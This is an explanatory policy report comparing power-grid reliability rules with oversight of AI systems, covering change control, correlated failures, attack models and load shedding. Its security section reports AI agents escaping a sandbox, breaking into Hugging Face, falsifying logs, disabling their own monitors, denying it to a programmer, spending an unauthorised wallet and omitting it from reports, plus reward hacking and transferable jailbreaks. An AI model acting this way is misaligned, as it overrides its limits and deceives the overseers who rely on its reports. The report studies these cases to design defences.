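A regulator could begin by testing both systems on the same cases, with correct answers prepared in advance. If the systems make Fᵢ and Fⱼ errors on T cases and their errors are independent, both should fail on about Fᵢ × Fⱼ ÷ T cases. For example, two triage models that each make 50 independent errors on 1,000 notes should both fail on about 2 or 3 notes. If 30% of their errors have a shared cause, as in the earlier example, both would fail on about 16.

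A test of this size is practical for a large hospital or a regulator. It can quickly reveal a badly chosen backup, but proving that a backup is excellent takes longer. By the rule of three, a tester would need 24,000 cases with no joint failure to show with 95% confidence that three models all fail together less than once in 8,000 cases.

The regulator should record how often both systems fail on the same case and, separately, how often they give the same wrong answer when they do. Suppose two models both fail on the same 2% of notes and make the same error in 60% of those cases. Comparing their outputs would miss the error in 1.2% of all notes and flag a disagreement in 0.8%. A hospital could correct more of the flagged errors by having more nurses review disagreements, but those reviews would not catch the errors in the other 1.2%. The regulator should also record results separately for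 rare and difficult cases, since a good average could hide frequent joint failures among them.

Preparing correct answers takes a lot of work, so an easier screening test would be useful. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose one based on file compression. Compression software saves space by finding repeated patterns. If two models' answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, the models probably write in similar ways. They applied this test to 38 models, using up to 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions, and adjusted for how often each character appeared.

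They then checked whether the results predicted shared errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose answers had the least in common scored 48% lower on a measure of shared wrong answers than the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing. The paper calls company and design labels "weak proxies" for independence, but bases this on earlier work, including that of Kim and colleagues, rather than on its own tests of the labels.

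The compression test doesn't require access to a model's internal workings, so a regulator could apply it to any model it can query. But the link is modest, and Tieman and Markou did not show that choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable. A regulator could use the test to decide which pairs of models to examine first, then check the result on real tasks.

Hospitals would waste effort if each did this work alone. There are 703 possible pairs of 38 models, but each model has to answer the test questions only once. A regulator could run the most widely used models through a shared set of triage cases and publish how often each pair fails together. The regulator would have to keep some of the cases secret, because developers who trained on them could make their models look independent when they were not.

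## Keeping rules and approvals up to date with changing systems

A hospital's tests of its AI triage system and backup may no longer apply once a provider changes the model behind either one. Grid regulators have more time to study equipment and rewrite their rules because most of what they approve stays in place for decades.

### How long the grid takes

Before a power station connects to the grid, engineers study whether the lines can carry its output and how the station would behave in a disturbance. The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026) reports a FERC official's estimate that connecting a generator now takes 375 days at best and roughly two years or more at worst. That is slow, but the plant may then run for 40 years with few major changes.

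Writing a standard often takes longer. FERC ordered new planning rules for solar and wind plants in October 2023, but a draft did not pass an industry vote until May 2026, according to NYSRC, New York's reliability council. Another project deals with an outdated reporting rule whose size thresholds suited conventional power stations, so companies did not have to report some widespread losses of solar power. That project, numbered 2023-01 for the year it started, was still on its second draft in January 2026, according to NYSRC. Texas RE (2026) lists it as approved at NERC in June. Texas RE also lists project 2022-04, on detailed simulations, as on hold in August.

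A reasonable estimate for a difficult standard is two to three years from the start of the project to a filing at FERC, though routine revisions may go faster. The standard may then be revised soon after it is approved. About a year after FERC approved the ride-through standard for solar and wind plants, a revised version won 88% approval in an industry vote, according to NYSRC.

First and Faugust recount that as early as 2006, FERC doubted whether a consensus process like NERC's could produce standards in time. FERC can set NERC a deadline, but the deadline must allow the industry to take part.

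NERC is now changing how it develops standards. It plans to retire its Standards Committee, which accepts requests for new standards and appoints the people who draft them. This may slow that work in the short term. According to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), the change has made it uncertain when two further projects on data centres can begin.

### How NERC handled a fast-moving problem

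AI data centres have tested how quickly NERC can act. In July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects grid equipment from voltage surges, failed in Virginia. The voltage disturbance made dozens of data centres switch to backup power, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid (Behr, 2026, *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*). There was no blackout, but a sudden loss of demand raises frequency and voltage, and NERC warned that the same reaction from a cluster of very large data centres could cause cascading outages.

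According to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026), NERC set up a task force in August 2024 and published its first white paper on the problem in July 2025. In September 2025 it issued an alert to find out how well prepared grid companies were. The answers were worrying: modelling tools could not predict how 77% of the data-centre load NERC evaluated would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

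After that, NERC sped up. Its Standards Committee accepted a request for new standards on 18 March 2026, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Accelerated Action Plan* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) set a 30 April deadline for public comments on the request. On 4 May NERC issued the third highest-level alert in its history. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that data-centre demand was changing within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

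The alert went to utilities and grid operators because data centres were not yet on NERC's register. It listed seven actions and gave companies until 3 August to respond, but the actions themselves were not mandatory, according to *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* (Marshall, 2026).

NERC had to decide which data centres to register before it could regulate them directly. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) reports that the thresholds proposed in April were 20 megawatts of demand and a connection at 60 kilovolts. By August the thresholds had risen to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts, so a 30-megawatt site that the first proposal could have covered no longer had to register.

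On 16 July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) made NERC's own timetable binding, directing it to file the first standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. Six days later, after an ordinary fault on the network of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, data centres cut their demand by about 3,800 megawatts, two and a half times the loss in 2024. In May, the data-centre trade association had told Marshall that better communication had greatly reduced such events in Virginia.

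The draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*) but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

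Eight months from accepting a request to filing is very fast for NERC, but it managed this partly by leaving the hardest requirement for later. NERC (2026) lists three new standards. As Meier summarises the August drafts, they require data-centre owners to:

- supply technical data and cooperate with studies before connecting
- share operating data and follow grid operators' instructions
- install equipment that records disturbances

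None of these drafts requires data centres to stay connected through a voltage disturbance, although data centres in Virginia disconnected during disturbances in 2024 and again in 2026. In August, an expert group was still preparing the request for such a standard. In *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) expect NERC's wider programme to run beyond the end of 2027.

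PJM, the regional operator that runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, did not wait and filed its own ride-through rules in November. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) quotes PJM as saying that the rules were meant to prevent a repeat of the July event.

Twenty-eight months after the first large Virginia event, NERC had filed rules but none was yet in force. This delay is barely tolerable for the grid, because data centres also take years to build. In the plan Ghosh and colleagues propose, a site starts up on its own power after about 24 months and connects to the grid after 48 to 60. A ride-through standard approved in 2028 could still apply to many sites before they connect.

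### How fast AI systems change

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of the leading AI model in the 28 months between February 2024 and June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks. A two-year rulemaking therefore spans about 15 such periods (104 weeks ÷ 7), and even NERC's eight-month effort would span about five. If a rule named a test at the start, developers might have made that test useless by the time the rule took effect.

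This count overstates the problem for a hospital, which does not have to switch models whenever a new one ranks first. But the product it already uses can also change, sometimes without a change of name.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes caused the model to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. Once the problem became obvious, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions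 late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

A few months later, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how one fault sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but an unrelated change on 29 August raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Users complained, but privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they complained about.

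In April 2026 Anthropic traced another set of complaints, this time about its programming tool Claude Code, to three product changes made since early March. One reduced how much the model reasoned by default, another contained a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and the third added an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic reversed the last of them on 20 April.

In both Anthropic cases the model's weights stayed the same, so an approval tied to a model's name and version would have remained valid throughout. An approval therefore has to cover the whole service, including its instructions, settings and servers. Since company tests missed problems that users noticed, a regulator also needs a way to collect complaints after each release.

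### How change control would work for AI

Grid companies already have to control changes to their software. NERC's standard CIP-010-4 covers the computer systems that matter most to the high-voltage grid. For each system, the company must record a baseline: the operating system, installed programs, open network ports and security patches. Someone must authorise any change from this baseline. Before making the change, the company works out which security controls it could affect. Afterwards, it checks that those controls still work, and it updates the baseline within 30 days. For the most critical systems, the company must normally try the change in a test environment first. It must also check these systems for unrecorded changes at least every 35 days.

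A second standard, CIP-007-6, requires companies to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days, they must install each patch that applies or write a dated plan to reduce the risk in some other way. The plan is useful when a hasty patch could itself cause a failure. These rules also have to keep up with technology. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* reports that FERC has approved 11 updated security standards so that companies can safely run virtual computers, several of which can share one machine.

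Change control assumes that a company can record what it has and can tell whether a change has broken anything. An AI provider can record a model's weights, instructions, settings and server software. A hospital that buys the service cannot, so the provider would have to keep the record and tell the hospital when anything in it changes. Telling whether a change has broken anything is much harder, because an engineer can list a computer's open ports before and after an update, but nobody can list everything a language model might now do differently.

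The simplest protection for the hospital is a fixed version of the model, which the provider promises not to change for a set period. The GPT-4o update would not have affected a customer on a fixed older version. However, a server fault could still affect that customer, as could the eventual retirement of the version. The hospital therefore also needs enough notice to test the replacement on its own triage notes before the old version is retired.

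In a staged release, the provider sends a small share of work to the new version and watches for trouble. This works well for outages, which show up within minutes. It is much slower for behavioural errors. Suppose the old version omits a drug from 1% of notes and the new one omits a drug from 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital needs to check about n notes from each version:

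n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With omission rates p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, n is about 2,300 notes. A hospital with 20 patients an hour produces 480 notes a day. If it sends a tenth of them to the new version, it needs 48 days to collect enough, which is about as long as the median leading model stays in the lead. Fifty similar hospitals could collect enough in a day by pooling their results. A regulator could organise this pooling even if it did not approve models.

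The last part is rollback, which means returning to the previous version. It is often easier for AI than for the grid because it requires no construction work. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because it still had that version. A rule could require providers to keep the previous version ready to run until the new one has passed its checks. Rollback helps least with misaligned conduct, because restoring an old model doesn't retrieve passwords that the new one has already copied.

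### Which changes need a new approval

Requiring approval for every change would delay improvements, and urgent fixes might come too late. A provider that makes two changes a week and waits four weeks for each approval would have about eight changes waiting at any time. It would probably bundle them into a few large updates, which would make it harder to identify which change caused a problem, as OpenAI's combined update shows. Reviewers with too many applications might also stop reading them carefully.

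If changes never needed approval, a company could get a cautious system approved and then alter it. Even an honest company's approval would eventually describe a system it no longer ran. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists this among five unresolved problems for an AI regulator, noting that one-off certification fails when systems change between measurements.

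NERC's draft standards for data centres take a middle course that AI regulators could copy. Planners must publish a definition of a "qualified change", and a data centre that wants to make one must go through a new study. Owners must also update their technical data at least every 13 months. A qualified change requires an extra update but does not restart the 13-month period, so extra updates cannot postpone the regular one.

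For the triage system, the rules might look like this:

| Change | What the provider or hospital should do |
|---|---|
| New servers or routing that should leave answers unaffected | Compare answers on a fixed set of cases, record the change and keep a rollback ready |
| New standing instructions or default settings | Give notice and rerun the tests for drug warnings and urgency |
| Retrained or replaced model | Rerun all tests, then use a staged release |
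| New power to act, such as reordering the queue | Get a new approval, even if the model is the same |
| New use, such as triage for children | Get a new approval for that use |
| Urgent security fix | Release at once, then complete the tests by a fixed deadline |

An AI system that gains a new power to act needs new approval, whatever its test scores, because this changes how much harm it can do. A retrained model should need new approval only if its test results have meaningfully declined.

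The rule must compare each update with the version the regulator last approved. If it compared each update only with the one before and allowed the omission rate to rise by 0.2 percentage points each time, ten updates could raise the rate from 1% to 3% without failing a check.

The grid's approach to change control also applies to AI service outages, and software companies already practise most of it. It applies only partly to behavioural errors, because a provider can record every change to a system but can test only a sample of the effects. It is weaker still against misaligned conduct, because a model that detects a retest may pass it by behaving differently than it does in use.

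### Who could keep the rules current

The table's entries can stay the same for years, but someone has to update the tests behind them by replacing those that no longer suit current models and adding new ones for unexpected failures, such as flattery. Thomas proposes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Covino's proposal to copy NERC is similar, because NERC's founders borrowed heavily from the SEC's system of self-regulation.

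FERC and the SEC differ mainly in what they can do if the industry is slow. FERC cannot write a standard itself, whereas the SEC can add to, delete from or cancel the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas expects that an industry body with no outside pressure would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. He would let an AI supervisor request a rule by a fixed date, as FERC can, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. To keep a politicised supervisor from taking over, he would limit its edits to listed subjects, require public comment and allow companies to go to court.

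NERC's work on data centres gives this idea only mild support. NERC met FERC's deadline, but it had proposed the date itself, so we can learn little from the case about an industry that would rather delay. A supervisor's threat to write a rule is also credible only if its staff know enough to write a good one. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's existing AI testing centre.

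He also wants independent members to outnumber industry members on the governing board by two or three. Technical staff would draft the rules and be paid around $1 million a year to attract good engineers. Safety officers from each developer would form a committee, modelled on one at NERC, that could warn the board about new risks. These warnings could help with problems that spread faster than the normal process can handle, if officers feel free to report on their own employers.

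The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that such a body would keep working quickly. The US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand coercive power to private organisations, so a body that can block a model's release needs close government supervision. That supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. FINRA's history supports this. Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control over self-regulation in 1975, and a federal appeals court has since found that FINRA probably cannot use an expedited process to expel a member before the SEC reviews the case.

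The objection is strong against fast punishments, but less so against fast updates to tests. Cato itself suggests that technical standards could change continuously while decisions to block a model go through slower procedures. A law could set the duty to retest after a qualified change and leave the list of tests to technical staff, who could revise it every month. Adding one test for flattery should not take a two-year ballot, though developers would need some protection, such as a short transition period.

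Cato would also replace the single body with several, each attached to an existing agency. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Specialists might update tests faster, much as PJM filed ride-through rules before NERC. But separate bodies can set inconsistent rules. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that six regional grid operators have proposed data-centre rules that differ on costs and on when a site must cut its demand. An AI developer sells one model nationwide, so it might have to satisfy several bodies at once.

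The Council on Foreign Relations is more concerned about independence and access than about whether there is one body or several. Developers currently decide which outsiders can test their models for each release. The Council argues that industry money should not pay for the standards that define a safe model, though companies could fund shared testing equipment. It also describes Google's proposal that developers submit models for review up to 30 days before release. This would allow a serious round of tests, and if the rule bound every developer, no company would fall behind its rivals by waiting. This review would not catch changes made after release, like the three described above.

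*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information, which Stan's outlet had not verified, that the three companies hope to launch the body by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The new body would have no government supervisor, and nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have. It could revise its tests quickly, but without real enforcement powers it would be like NERC in 2003, which could identify violations but not punish them.

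The US government has a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December and set dates for the first steps. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for internal controls, including checks that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and an independent board committee is to aim to meet to review compliance.

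These dates are far sooner than NERC could manage, and continuous monitoring suits systems that change every few weeks. But each company sets its own internal standards, and the announced steps don't define which changes require a retest. Because the accord is voluntary, the government could not fine a company that met every date and then loosened its standards in February.

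## Protecting against attackers and against the AI system itself

Contingency lists, reserves and change control mainly guard against accidental failures, such as lightning striking a line. An attacker looks for the failure that does the most damage, so a system that survives nearly every accident may still be easy to bring down.

### Failures that happen and failures that are chosen

Suppose a grid has 1,000 components and can survive the loss of any one of them, so it meets the N-1 rule, but five pairs of components would each black out the whole region if both failed together. The grid has 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), so a random pair has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of those five. If two components failed together at random ten times a year, the region could expect one such blackout about every 10,000 years.

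An attacker who knows the five pairs picks one of them every time. Even an attacker who could only narrow the search to 50 pairs, including those five, would succeed one time in ten.

In *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) therefore advise civilian planners to prepare for what is possible instead of what seems likely. In about 70 exercises to find weak points in real infrastructure, their teams found that public sources often contained everything needed to plan a devastating attack.

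### Searching for the worst attack

Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, treat an attack as a contest with two moves. The attacker disables a set of components, limited by the number of people available. The operator then reroutes power to keep the losses as small as possible. The planner looks for the attack that does the most damage even after the operator's best response:

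worst damage = max over attacks (min over responses (damage))

They tried this with six attackers on a standard test grid with 2,850 megawatts of demand. One plan, which cut six sets of power lines, immediately removed 48% of the supply. Another hit a substation and three lines and removed 44%. The second plan did more harm overall because they assumed that a transformer takes 768 hours to replace and a line only 72 hours to repair. When they searched for the greatest loss over the whole repair period, the worst plan they found caused a loss of about 558,000 megawatt-hours. Protecting the two substations in that plan reduced the worst loss to about 272,000 megawatt-hours.

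The model leaves out cascades and cyberattacks, so a real attack could do more damage than it predicts. The search method also isn't guaranteed to find the most damaging attack plan. But the model assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge of the grid and of how the operator will respond. *The Value of Recovery Transformers in Protecting an Electric Transmission Grid* (Salmeron and Wood, 2015) defends this as a cautious assumption that saves planners from guessing what attackers intend or how much they know.

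A ranked list of important components can lead planners to protect the wrong ones, because the attacker's best target changes once some components are safe. Brown and colleagues used a test grid with 69 lines, where the attacker could cut four and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour. Protecting the four lines in that attack, plus the best four others, reduced the cost to about $538,000. The best plan reduced it to about $421,000 and protected only two of the original four lines.

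### How grid rules deal with attackers

In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Operators rerouted power and avoided a blackout, but the following year FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on physical attacks. The standard requires owners to identify substations whose loss could cause a cascading failure and to have an independent party check their assessment.

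Together with NERC's cybersecurity standards and its voluntary programmes, this gives the grid six main defences:

- Classifying assets: companies rate their control systems as high, medium or low impact, according to the harm that misuse could do to the grid.
- Limiting access: staff need an approved reason to use the more important systems and a background check at least every seven years. Companies must remove a departing employee's access within 24 hours.
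- Separating networks: control systems sit behind a monitored boundary, and staff who connect remotely to the more important ones go through an intermediate computer.
- Checking suppliers: companies assess the security risks of a purchase and check that software really comes from its maker.
- Sharing warnings: NERC runs a centre that passes information about threats to grid companies.
- Holding exercises: companies with higher-impact systems test their response plans at least every 15 months, and NERC runs a continent-wide simulated attack every two years.

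All six rest on the premise that the equipment has no aims of its own. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by going to substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. The breakers had opened on the hackers' commands, but they did not resist when staff closed them.

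Staff are the one part of the grid that has aims, and the rules account for this. Background checks and access limits exist partly because an employee might sabotage the grid. These measures are a better starting point for AI than the rules for electrical transformers.

### What is different about AI

Attackers can exploit a weakness in an AI model wherever the model is used. Suppose someone finds that a certain phrase in a referral letter makes a hospital's triage system mark the patient as urgent. The phrase would probably work at every hospital that uses the same version in a similar way. Identical grid relays also share software flaws, but the manufacturer can usually find and correct the faulty code. An AI developer who blocks one phrase, however, may leave many similar ones that still work.

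Some weaknesses also transfer between models. Andy Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that text designed to defeat the safeguards of freely downloadable models also worked on commercial models they could not inspect. It succeeded in most attempts against GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of attempts against Claude 2. Changing suppliers may therefore help, but a hospital can't assume that it will.

The larger difference is that the AI system may itself act outside its authorisation. Running many copies of a model also makes this worse. If 1,000 clerks each independently have a 1% chance of misusing a password, about ten will misuse it. If 1,000 copies of a model each have the same 1% chance but all respond identically, there is a 99% chance that none misuses it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of misuses is ten in both cases, but security staff who could handle ten might be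 overwhelmed by 1,000.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they communicated through an internal service for installing software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. But not all copies behaved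 the same way, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained some internal data and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

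The apparent motive was to pass the test. Many agents had tasks that could not be completed as intended. They soon found the answers another way, but they believed an automated scorer would check their method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so those answers would have passed.

The two accounts differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI names looking up solutions online as a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues think learning how the scorer worked mattered more. They had an AI model classify the main motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues didn't check this classification closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

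Accounts also differ on whether the agents understood what they were doing. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI did not know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The records released in August support the employee's remark better than the claim that the AI did not know. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, but continued anyway.

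At least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained deliberately false entries. The false entries the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. But the investigators could not rule out better-hidden changes. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material, and they acknowledged that it might have misled them.

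### How much was ordinary bad security?

Ordinary security and testing failures explain much of the incident. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A faulty task also led to some of the earliest unauthorised behaviour. In May, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, and it tried to break into the software service to get them.

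OpenAI also failed several times to act on signs that models were getting out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to the test and to an earlier message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents ran without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Even with a reduction that large, many attempts could still occur across enough runs. If the rate fell from one run in 100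 to one in 10,000, a million runs would still produce about 100 attempts.

Poor security let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. Ordinary test software with the same access would have stopped when it could not finish its task. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of tools, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* cites a similar explanation from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. If a scorer doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the cheating, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

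Financiarul describes four more cases from June. In one, an agent looking for public information got into an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell the testers. In another, a government website blocked an agent's request for hospital-bed data, and the agent got round the block. A third agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not provided. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, adds that the agent left the spending out of its report. The fourth agent connected to the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

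Two cases from October happened during ordinary coding work inside OpenAI, so faulty tests cannot explain them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent, told not to send messages on the office chat app, switched off alerts to the security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not done so. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggests that the agents may have been following routine instructions too persistently, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

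There is therefore strong evidence that the agents knowingly exceeded their authorisation, and that better security would have prevented much of the damage. There is much less evidence that they had a lasting goal of harming people or escaping control. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot". That is reasonable even if the agents only wanted to pass a test, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion either way.

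### Security tools that keep their value

Access limits work against both outside attackers and the AI system because they don't require anyone to predict what either will try. The triage system needs to read waiting patients' records and write notes, but it doesn't need the hospital's email or payroll, so it should have no password for them. The grid's 24-hour deadline for removing access is too long for AI, because the agents in July obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems less than a day after they found the first exposed logins. An AI agent's access should instead expire automatically when its task ends.

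Separating networks also applies to AI, but every connection between them needs attention. OpenAI says its new controls should prevent one compromised program or service from opening a route to the internet. This applies the N-1 rule to security, and it has the same weakness as the grid in the opening example. In July the agents combined several flaws, so testers need to look for harmful combinations as well as single failures.

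Companies should classify each system by what an intruder could reach from it, as well as by the harm its loss would cause. A service for installing software would look unimportant if ranked only by the harm from losing it, but the agents used one to get out.

Supplier checks offer only partial protection. Some of the flaws the agents used were previously unknown, so asking suppliers about known problems would not have revealed them. Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test, so no check on its own AI suppliers would have protected it.

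Shared warnings are more useful when many organisations use the same model, because one hospital's discovery of a weakness can protect the rest. The warning may also tell attackers about the weakness, so developers need time to prepare a fix before the details become public. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), quoting Reuters, reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

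Exercises are still useful too, provided that the AI system sometimes plays the attacker. Hospital staff could list everything the triage system has access to and consider the worst it could do with that access. Surprise makes such exercises more useful. In a model of a stretch of the US border, Brown and colleagues estimated an 11% chance of detecting an intruder who could see all the defences, including two checkpoints and a helicopter. A smaller set of hidden defences, placed on the intruder's expected route, raised this to 60%. They caution that the exact figures are questionable and that intruders would eventually learn about the hidden defences. AI testers should likewise keep some checks secret and change them often.

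### Evidence that loses its value

Grid operators mostly trust their equipment's readings, and they can check one meter against others. An AI agent's account of its own work is much weaker evidence, as the false denial in October and the missing payment in June show. A hospital should compare the triage system's reports with records that the system cannot change, such as the patient database's own log of who opened each file. Separate records helped investigators in July, when some agents edited the activity logs within their reach. The investigators found no sign that agents had altered the separate records afterwards. These records must also be on a secure system, since agents later gained control of part of OpenAI's network.

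Failure probabilities based on accidents also don't apply when an agent is trying to get through. Suppose each of two barriers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If they fail independently, both fail about once in a million times. Now suppose an agent can try 1,000 different approaches on each barrier, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. It has a 63% chance of getting through a given barrier (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about a 40% chance of getting through both. If agents share what they learn, as they did in July, one agent's success can let the others through.

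Even 3,000 clean triage notes are little evidence of what the system would do if it came across an exposed password or an impossible task. A system that recognises the test may also behave differently in use. Until testers can rule that out, a good test score is a weak reason to give the system access it does not need.

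## Stopping a failure while it is happening

Some failures will get past every test, backup and access limit, so operators also need a way to reduce the damage once one has started. Grid operators do this by quickly disconnecting some customers so that the others keep power.

### How the grid sheds load

When a power station fails, the remaining generators briefly cover the gap with energy stored in their spinning rotors. The rotors slow down together, so the frequency falls across the whole grid at almost the same time. The rate of fall, in cycles per second (hertz) each second, is about:

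60 × (lost power ÷ capacity of running generators) ÷ (2 × H)

H is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the generators' full output. Suppose the running generators have a capacity of 50,000 megawatts and H is 4. If the grid loses 2,500 megawatts, the frequency falls by about 0.38 hertz each second (60 × 0.05 ÷ 8). If nothing else responded, it would drop from 60 hertz to 59.3 in under two seconds.

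No operator can react that quickly, so relays on local lines measure the frequency and disconnect customers at preset values. In February 2021 the Texas relays had these settings:

| Frequency | Share of demand disconnected | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 59.3 hertz | 5% | 5% |
| 58.9 hertz | A further 10% | 15% |
| 58.5 hertz | A further 10% | 25% |

For slower shortages, operators order utilities to cut a certain number of megawatts. The utilities choose which lines to disconnect, and they normally try to spare hospitals.

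Texas came close to a total blackout on 15 February 2021, during the freeze. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021) reports that the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes at that level, many generators would have disconnected to protect themselves. The frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, which was not low enough to trigger the automatic relays. Operators prevented a total blackout by ordering power cuts, which later reached 20,000 megawatts. At least 210 people died during the event.

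If shedding load is not enough, a grid may separate into regions, some of which can keep running. In the 2003 blackout, part of western New York stayed on, and operators used it to help restore power to neighbouring areas.

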